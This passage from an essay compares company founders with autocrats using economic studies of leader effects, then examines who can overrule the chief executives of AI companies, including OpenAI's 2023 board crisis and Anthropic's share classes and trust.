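| Enron | Board waives its conflict rules, 1999 | Press, then lenders, 2001 | About 2 years |
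| Meta (denies the claims) | Most independent votes back a child-safety proposal, 2021 | State lawsuit and trial, 2026 | About 5 years |

No board at these companies acted before someone outside it had raised the alarm and kept pressing. How soon a founder was stopped seems to have depended more on the company's need for money than on the founder's share of the votes. WeWork and Uber were spending far more than they earned and needed new investors, and FTX depended on customers leaving their deposits in place, so bad publicity ended the founders' control within months. Hollinger and Meta could fund themselves from profits, and Theranos had raised enough to survive for almost three years after the first newspaper article. A company that can fund itself can ignore most of the people who might refuse to deal with it, which leaves courts and regulators to restrain it, and they are slow.

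In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales also studied 216 fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light, journalists 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with a much reduced job. Financial rewards made employees more likely to speak up. American law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries.

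## How far do heads of companies resemble autocrats?

Some founders in these cases faced about as little opposition inside their companies as dictators face inside their governments, but the worst of these founders did far less damage than the worst dictators. Economists have compared business and political leaders on two measurable points, how much difference one leader makes and how widely results vary when a leader has few checks. Other comparisons, such as who keeps a leader in office and what he can do to the people under him, rest more on argument than on data.

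### How much one national leader matters

A country may grow quickly because its ruler governs well or because he took office at the start of a boom. Voters and generals also tend to remove leaders in bad times, so ordinary changes of leader can't show which explanation is right. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since such deaths have little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each of the 57 usable deaths they found among 1,108 national leaders between 1945 and 2000.

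Growth in these countries varies a lot from year to year whoever is in charge, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Even if leaders made no difference, the gap between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6²/5, or 14.4. If leaders differ in quality by a typical θ points of growth a year, and each new leader is unrelated to the last, that adds 2θ². The ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected from chance is then

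J = 1 + 5θ²/36.

Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31, which implies a θ of about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average would therefore add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make the economy about 16 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. For autocrats alone, J was 1.62 and θ about 2.1. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect of a leader's death was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature.

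In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7 per cent under Samora Machel and 2.4 per cent after he died. But growth fell after other leaders' deaths, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. Neither a leader's age nor his years in power predicted whether growth would improve after he died. If long rule reliably made autocrats worse, growth should have improved more after the deaths of long-serving ones.

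Other economists have questioned whether leaders matter more in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to growth. They found that few had a statistically significant effect, and that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to have one than leaders of democracies.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested whether national leaders affect growth, using a method that also works for companies. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders, kept each leader's time in office the same, and calculated how much of the variation in growth the shuffled leaders appeared to explain. A leader placed in the wrong years can't have caused the growth in those years, so this measures how much leaders would appear to explain by luck. In democracies the real leaders explained 38.9 per cent of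 the variation and the shuffled ones 39.1 per cent, so there was no sign that leaders affected growth.

In countries that were always autocracies, the real leaders explained more of the variation in growth than the shuffled ones. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 23 per cent of that variation, although the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found a similar and clearer effect in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy. Two quite different methods therefore support the view that leaders matter more when they face fewer constraints, but the evidence is not strong enough to settle the question.

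### How much one chief executive matters

Early studies divided the variation in profits among the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive, and attributed a substantial share to the chief executive. In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that most of this share was luck. Suppose a company's profits vary purely by chance, and four executives each run it for five years. Their five-year averages will still differ, and on average those differences will account for 3/19, or about 16 per cent, of the variation in profits. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a method better suited to such data gave an effect well above chance. Fitza answered that the effect was still mostly luck.

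Berry and Fowler side with Fitza. They argue that the usual methods also mistake runs of good years for the work of whoever was in charge. When they shuffled the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies, the real executives did not explain significantly more of the variation than the shuffled ones on eight of nine measures, including profitability and investment. The exception was cash holdings. If the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of at least one such result by luck alone.

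Bertrand and Schoar (2003) had reached a different conclusion in *Managing with Style*, which followed about 500 senior managers who moved between companies. If a manager's first company earned 1 percentage point more on its assets than expected, his next company tended to earn about 0.3 points more. The next company showed no such pattern in the three years before he arrived, so the board had not simply hired him to continue an existing trend. A manager at the 75th percentile was associated with a return on assets about 3 points higher than otherwise expected, and one at the 25th percentile with a return about 3 points lower. The average return was 16 per cent.

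Bertrand and Schoar don't claim that the managers caused these differences, since boards choose whom to hire. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) reports that in 2013 Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not reproduce the result in a larger sample.

Illness and death remove an executive without anyone choosing to. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared how Danish companies performed under the same chief executive when that executive spent more or less time in hospital. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, especially in growing companies and those controlled by a family. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Most of the 12,753 companies were small or medium-sized, and in such companies the chief executive may personally handle the main customers. These results show that having someone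 in charge matters, but not that one competent person would do better than another.

Share price movements after executives die suddenly come closer to measuring the difference between one executive and the next. The first such study, by Bruce Johnson and others in 1985, covered 53 executives, 33 of them chief executives. Most later studies found an average reaction close to zero. Jenter and colleagues found the same for 152 sudden deaths between 1980 and 2012, but showed that large gains and losses were cancelling out. Over four days, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 per cent of their value and another tenth gained at least 11 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in each direction over a normal four-day period.

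Share prices reacted most strongly to the deaths of founders. When a founder under 59 died, shares fell by an average of 5.9 per cent, and when one over 65 died, they rose by 7.0 per cent. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are more entrenched, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgement. The groups are small, and investors can be wrong about executives, but their reactions predicted which companies were more likely to fail over the next three years. Companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

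The difference in company size helps reconcile these findings. Half the companies in the study of deaths had assets of less than $92 million, while Berry and Fowler studied some of the largest companies in America. In the smallest third of companies in the study of deaths, a sudden death cut the share price by almost 7 per cent, but in the largest third it made no reliable difference. Large companies may also choose their executives from a narrow pool of similar people, so replacing one with another would change little even if the job itself were important. Berry and Fowler think something similar may happen in democracies.

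| | Autocrats | Democratic leaders | Heads of large American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders replaced in an average year | 5.5% | 27% | 11% |
| Time in office implied by that rate | 18 years | Under 4 years | 9 years |
| Fall in the chance of replacement after a markedly better year | 0.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.5–1.5 points |
| Share of variation in results explained by who leads | About 23% | None detectable | None detectable on 8 of 9 measures |

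The figures in the table come from Berry and Fowler's data, except for the times in office, which are one divided by the replacement rate. A "markedly better year" is one standard deviation better, measured by growth for countries and by two measures of return on assets for companies. Heads of companies stay about half as long as autocrats. The previous year's profits barely affect whether they keep their jobs, perhaps because boards pay more attention to share prices or because many departures are retirements. On the last measure, the typical chief executive is closer to a democratic leader than to an autocrat. But the typical chief executive is a hired manager who answers to a board, so this is weak evidence about founders whom nobody can remove.

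### Bigger successes and bigger failures

If several people have to agree on a decision, their mistakes can partly cancel out. Suppose five directors each estimate what a project is worth, and each is typically wrong by $20 million in either direction. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the five estimates is typically wrong by about $9 million. An equally accurate executive who decides alone is typically wrong by the full $20 million. The benefit disappears if the directors all make the same mistake, or if they agree with the executive to please him.

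Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested whether companies' results vary more when the chief executive has more power in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), using large American companies in the 1990s. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only insider on its board, or also held the titles of chairman and president. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns. The theory predicts more very good results as well as more very bad ones, so this doesn't mean that these companies did worse on average. Companies in volatile industries may also prefer to give one person more power, which would produce the same pattern. The economists tried to allow for this, but it is hard to rule out.

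Growth also varies more in autocracies. In Berry and Fowler's data, its standard deviation was 7.4 points within countries that were always autocracies, compared with 5.9 points within countries that changed system. Ahmed Mobarak found in 2005 that democracies tend to have steadier growth than other countries. Part of the gap may come from poor statistics. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of night-time light and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth by about a third. Such exaggeration would make good years look better than they were. Many autocracies also depend on exports such as oil, whose prices they don't control.

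So the evidence points the same way for companies and countries, but a wide spread of results matters much less to a shareholder than to a citizen. Suppose half of all powerful executives raise their company's value by 50 per cent and the other half lower it by 30 per cent. An investor who divides his money equally among 100 such companies gains about 10 per cent. A citizen usually has only one country and can't offset its ruler's mistakes with another ruler's successes. Shareholders also can't lose more than they put in, while an autocrat's subjects can lose their lives. A founder's defenders can therefore reasonably say that investors should accept his gambles, but that argument doesn't apply to anyone who cannot spread the risk or refuse it.

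### Whom a leader has to please

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow gave a general account of why rulers behave as they do. They assume that every leader wants to stay in office and therefore looks after the people whose support he needs, whom they call the winning coalition. This coalition may be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party officials in a dictatorship.

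Suppose a ruler can spend $1 million either on cash for his supporters or on a road worth $1 to each of 5 million citizens. If he needs the support of 1,000 people, he can give each of them $1,000, so he hands out the cash. If he needs 2 million supporters, each would get only 50 cents, so he builds the road. He switches when he needs more than a million supporters. His character is the same in both cases, so this is an example of bad conduct caused by a lack of restraint rather than by selection or corruption.

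The coalition's size relative to the pool of possible members also matters. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from a million people, each supporter knows that a new ruler could easily do without him, so he stays loyal for modest rewards and the ruler can keep more for himself. This would explain why many dictators hold rigged elections, which give a great many people a nominal role while the ruler depends on only a few.

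Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied the idea to business in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). A listed company has many small shareholders with a nominal say, a few large ones with real influence, and a handful of directors and senior managers whom the chief executive cannot do without. If a company splits $10 million equally among its ten directors, each receives $1 million. If it instead adds $10 million to the company's value, a director with a thousandth of the shares gains only $10,000. This fits Khanna, Kim and Lu's finding that fraud is more common where directors and executives probably owe the chief executive their jobs.

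The political evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had not properly separated the size of the coalition from other features of democracy, and that some of the main results disappeared once the two were separated. The theory may also work less well for a founder with a majority of the votes. A dictator depends on soldiers and police who could turn on him, while this founder needs nobody else's vote. His position rests on a share register that courts will enforce, which makes him more secure in that respect than almost any dictator.

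A founder may behave better than an autocrat because losing power is less dangerous for him. Among the leaders Jones and Olken counted, assassins killed 28 and another 21 died in coups, together about one in 23. A ruler who may die if he loses power has a strong reason to imprison rivals and pay off the army. Travis Kalanick was still a billionaire after he lost his job at Uber. A founder has much less reason to do terrible things to stay in charge, so his record may understate what the same person would do if his life depended on keeping control. But a founder who doesn't need anyone's support also has less reason to please anyone.

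### Power over staff

Employees come closer than shareholders to being an executive's subjects. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls it private if the people under it have no say in the rules and no right to an explanation. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments. Employers can decide what staff wear, when they may talk and when they may use the toilet. In most states they can also dismiss people for many things they say or do outside work. Anderson grants that an employer's heaviest penalty is usually dismissal, which she compares to exile.

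Her conclusion applies equally to companies with scattered shareholders and to those a founder controls. Even the "dictatorship" portfolio of Gompers and colleagues takes its name from how its companies treated shareholders, not staff. Founder control does not add to an employer's legal authority over his staff, but it removes a board that might have objected to how he used that authority.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had rejected this sort of comparison in 1972. They argued that an employer who fires a worker has no more power over him than a customer has over a grocer she stops buying from. Tyler Cowen, an economist who replied to Anderson in the same book, thinks she underrates competition for workers, which pushes companies to offer decent conditions. He also points out that some rules she dislikes protect employees from one another. Anderson answers that the right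 to leave doesn't make a government less dictatorial for those living under it, and that nobody would deny Mussolini was a dictator just because Italians could emigrate.

Much of this disagreement depends on how hard it is for workers to leave. A skilled engineer with several offers can change jobs easily, but Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about a quarter less six years later. Evan Starr and his co-authors estimated that about 18 per cent of American workers in 2014 had signed agreements not to join a competitor. Anderson's argument is more convincing for workers like these than for the OpenAI staff whose threat to leave brought back their chief executive.

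Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras, who defend the comparison between companies and states, conclude that employees should share in governing the company. German law has long required something like this. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 change that ended the requirement for newly incorporated companies of one type. The older companies, which still had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, invested more than the newer ones and were not clearly less profitable, so sharing power with staff need not ruin a company. The study doesn't show whether a third of the seats would stop a determined executive, and the owners can still outvote the workers.

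### Why corporate failures are usually smaller

Even an employer who treats his staff badly has less power over them than a dictator has over his subjects. Company heads and dictators differ at least as much in other ways.

| | Company | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person who objects | Can resign, sell shares or buy elsewhere | May go to prison, and may not be free to emigrate |
| Disputes with the leader | Go to a judge he did not appoint | Go to a judge he can dismiss |
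| A better-run competitor | Takes customers and staff | Rarely takes over the country |
| Money | Comes from buyers, lenders and investors who can refuse | Comes from taxes, natural resources or printing money |
| Force | He must call the police | He commands the police and the army |
| Failure | Bankruptcy ends his control and passes the assets to others | The ruler may stay, and so must most of the people |

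The famine in China from 1959 to 1961 shows what can happen without any of the protections in the middle column. Mao's government forced farmers into communes and set grain quotas based on greatly exaggerated harvests. Officials took the grain, punished those who reported shortages, and often stopped hungry villagers from leaving. No independent newspaper or court could contradict them. Most estimates put the death toll between 15 and 45 million. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because its government has to face voters and critics.

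The mistakes behind the famine resemble those in the corporate cases. Mao was overconfident, subordinates told him what he wanted to hear, and he persisted with a failing plan. Holmes ignored warnings too, but her laboratory staff could leave and write to inspectors she did not control, and patients could go to another laboratory. Mao's mistakes did far more harm because he could take people's food by force and nobody outside his government could stop him.

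Competition and the need for money also restrain leaders, but often more slowly or not at all. The need for money did little to restrain Hollinger or Meta, and it does as little to restrain some states. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic, and one likely reason is that rulers with oil money don't have to bargain with taxpayers. Steady profits put a founder in roughly the same position, with less need to bargain with investors.

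Customers, staff and rivals can restrain the head of a company only if that person cannot use force against them. A company that could arrest its critics would not have to fear resignations, and one that could close its competitors would not have to fear losing customers. Courts matter for the same reason, since they stop the head of a company from taking by force what others refuse to give. Companies' inability to use force and the independence of the courts therefore probably explain more of the gap between corporate and political disasters than the other differences do.

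The English East India Company is the best test because it had an army. It gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. When drought and crop failure brought famine in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting taxes and gave little relief. Estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million. Its shareholders in London elected the directors every year, so it was not badly run by the standards of corporate governance. But its subjects in Bengal had no votes, no independent court that could restrain the company, and little chance of escaping its tax collectors. Parliament passed an act to begin bringing the company under control only in 1773, after the company had asked the government for a loan. This is a single case from a violent period, and other rulers of the time also neglected famines. Even so, it suggests that companies do less harm than states mainly because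 states prevent them from using force, not because business produces gentler leaders.

Some companies have caused harm on a political scale without using force. Smoking kills around 7 or 8 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and American tobacco companies spent decades denying risks their own scientists knew about. Most of these companies had ordinary shareholders and independent directors. Their customers could in theory stop buying, but nicotine is addictive and the companies hid information that would have helped them decide. The courts were also slow to act because the deaths came years after the first cigarette. No single executive was responsible, and each company could expect a rival to sell the cigarettes if it stopped. Customers' right to leave does much less to limit harm when a product hurts them slowly and is hard to give up.

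## Who can overrule the heads of the AI companies?

Six companies lead AI development in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google and Google DeepMind), Microsoft, and SpaceX (which owns xAI). At most of them, someone could in theory overrule the chief executive, but an attempt to do so can fail.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a stricter standard. They say that people control a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and have something to lose by failing to do so. The power to warn, audit or recommend doesn't count. A company that claims someone can stop it should:

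- name that person;
- give the date when the power took effect;
- publish a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- point to a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation.

Under the paper's proposal, a company's statement that it has never stopped anything is preferable to a description of its procedures. The paper doesn't test whether companies that meet the proposed standard behave better. The last requirement may also be too weak, because OpenAI's directors used their power in 2023 and their decision was reversed.

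These were the positions in November 2026.

| Company | Who holds the votes? | Who appoints directors? | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who can halt a model's release? | Has anyone used these powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, staff and a non-profit foundation | The foundation | The board | The chief executive; the foundation's safety committee can overrule him | The board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days; no known case of the committee halting a release |
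| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly, 50.1% | A trust picks four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the rest | The board | Management, under the board | No known case |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | The board, which he can replace | Zuckerberg | No known case |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half | Page and Brin | The board, which they can replace | Management, under the board | No dismissal |
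| Microsoft | Many shareholders, none near a majority | Shareholders, every year | The board | Management, under the board | Directors pressed Steve Ballmer before he retired |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, about 82% | Musk | Only holders of Class B shares, nearly all of which are his | Musk | No known case |

AI companies sometimes choose to hold back a model. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months in 2019, and Anthropic decided not to release an early version of its model Claude in 2022. These decisions show that executives can stop a release, but not that anyone else can stop one the executives want.

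### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It set up a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's directors kept control and had no duty to earn profits for investors. They chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, owned almost none of the company.

- On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.
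- Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive.
- On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal.
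- Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Travis Kalanick lost his job at Uber, despite having 16 per cent of the votes, because large investors wanted him out, whereas Altman got his back with almost no shareholder votes because investors and staff wanted him to stay.

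The staff may have been right, since they worked with Altman every day. The directors also offered no public evidence for their charge, which gave the staff little reason to change their minds. But the staff's loyalty and financial interests would have given them reason to support Altman even if the directors had been right, so we can't tell from the letter which side was right.

People still disagree about why the board acted. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think concern for OpenAI's safety mission was apparently at least part of the reason. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review for the new board found that a breakdown in trust, not worry about safety, prompted the decision. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learnt of ChatGPT's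 release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, pointed to the review and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the matter. If Toner's account is right, the directors lacked the ability to detect a problem in time, which is the first thing Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for.

### Testimony about Altman's candour

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep it a non-profit. He asked the court to undo the commercial structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury decided in about two hours that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against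 OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a commitment or whether Altman was honest.

Musk's lawyer cited eight people, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, paused for a long time when asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, then answered, "Not always." She added that he had undermined her work and set executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for more than a year. Court documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI.

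Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson and that he generally stepped aside from decisions where he might have a conflict of interest. Taylor said Altman had been open about those conflicts. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of character assassination, and the company portrayed Musk as having wanted control for himself.

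Witnesses on both sides had interests in the outcome. Musk controls xAI, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, while Taylor and Achiam hold posts at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but they later testified that they already had doubts about him, so people who signed did not necessarily believe he was honest. Some probably signed because they thought the company would collapse without him.

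### The new OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell all its equity and keep control, because its power over the board comes from a special Class N share. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wants the SEC to delay OpenAI's planned listing until the company discloses more about the risks of this arrangement.

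OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general that strengthens the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has a legal veto over him. OpenAI can name the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and date its power, which meets the first two requirements in *Who Can Say No?*. The company cannot yet meet the last without a case in which the committee has overruled the executives.

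Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a company they help run. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. These appointments reduce the problem, but the two of them can't outvote the other directors.

Fried thinks OpenAI's restructuring changed little. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that Altman selected the present board and that its directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He may be overstating Altman's role in choosing the board, since press accounts at the time described the first new directors as a compromise between Altman and the people who had dismissed him. Fried doesn't expect these directors to do anything drastic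 soon, but he thinks people should judge such arrangements over decades, with less agreeable successors in mind. He also suspects that if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen it.

### Guardians who backfire

Most critics of public-interest directors expect them to give in to investors, whose money the company needs. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) raise the opposite worry, that such directors may do too much. They looked for companies whose mission conflicted sharply with profit, and which had raised money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians of the mission override those investors. They found only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

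When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors who chose their own successors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, who sold the ice cream in territories that Israel controls. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI's directors also endangered investors and defeated their own purpose, since Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers eventually left.

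Two cases are very little evidence. The losses at Unilever also had other causes, including rising costs in 2021 and an unpopular bid for another company in early 2022. If the review of Altman's dismissal is right, OpenAI's directors acted because they couldn't trust him, not to stop a dangerous product, which weakens the comparison with Ben & Jerry's. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer today if they had done nothing. Fried and Reiter are still right on the narrower point that a guardian who uses a power and loses can end up with less influence than before, so threatening to use the power may be more useful than using it.

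They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, as they understood it in May 2026, because a large enough majority of stockholders could remove its guardians. This "kill switch" should make the guardians more cautious about harming investors, but it also limits how much they can do for the public.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares.

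- Class A shares are for the public and carry one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote.
- A single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders. It has 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and issuing more stock can't dilute it.
- A single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove most of the directors.
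- Class N shares mainly belong to business partners such as Amazon and Google and ordinarily have no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N share.
- Class E shares let employees other than the founders vote on a few matters.

Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct its 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The arrangement ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, now need two others to form a majority. If only three founders were left, any two could control the general vote.

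The founders' holdings, which Financial Express lists from the filing, total 1.7 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Under the private-benefit formula, a controller with a tenth of the equity would give up as much as $9 of the company's value for $1 of private benefit. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent and raise the figure to $49. However, the formula treats the group as one person, and four people are less likely than one to agree to waste money on something only one of them enjoys. The formula also counts only value to shareholders, so it does not distinguish a founder who delays a profitable model for fear of hurting people from one who wastes money on a pet project.

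Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying it needs the freedom to put the public first. In its filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warns that their decisions may hurt the value of the public's shares and that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Jarvis (2026), *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, objects that investors must take it on faith that the founders will always do the right thing.

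Seven founders are harder to lead astray than one if they make different mistakes. But these seven left OpenAI over shared convictions, and some have known one another for more than a decade, so they may well make the same mistakes.

The trust is the main check on them. It should have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and four were in place at the time of the filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the head of a global health charity, who chairs it;
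- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but the directors they choose could (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to replace those four directors. On paper, this makes Amodei easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk.

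Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the structure "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Anthropic also counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust has power over the board. It uses the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

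The power to override Anthropic's trust may also have changed hands. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the founders and their employees can together remove the powers of the trust that supervises the founders. OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive during the company's crisis in November 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. At the time, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That would be reassuring if it meant that directors and founders could settle a dispute without wrecking the company, but much less so if it meant that the founders would always win.

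The prospectus also does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, which it has since revised, gave the main decisions on a model's risks to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Jared Kaplan, another of the seven founders, was the officer at the time. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

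Anthropic plans to stagger its board once the founders' special share ends. It may want this defence against hostile buyers because it has long worried about authoritarian rulers getting hold of AI. But while the trust keeps its own share, even a buyer with every Class A vote could fill only three of the seven seats, so staggering would matter more if the trust lost its power too.

### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

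Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of Meta's votes and about 13 per cent of its equity. His share of the votes cast in 2026 was about 69 per cent, because many other shareholders don't vote. He is chairman and chief executive.

In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his fortune and keep control, much as Anthropic's founders can. Shareholders sued. Their court filings quoted text messages in which a member of the committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg advised him during the talks. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial, so no court ruled on whether the committee had acted properly.

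Meta has given one outside body, its Oversight Board, binding power over some of its decisions. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and has often overturned the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, but it cannot block a product or a model. Zuckerberg has therefore shown that a founder with a majority of the votes can agree to obey outsiders, but only on questions where he gives up little.

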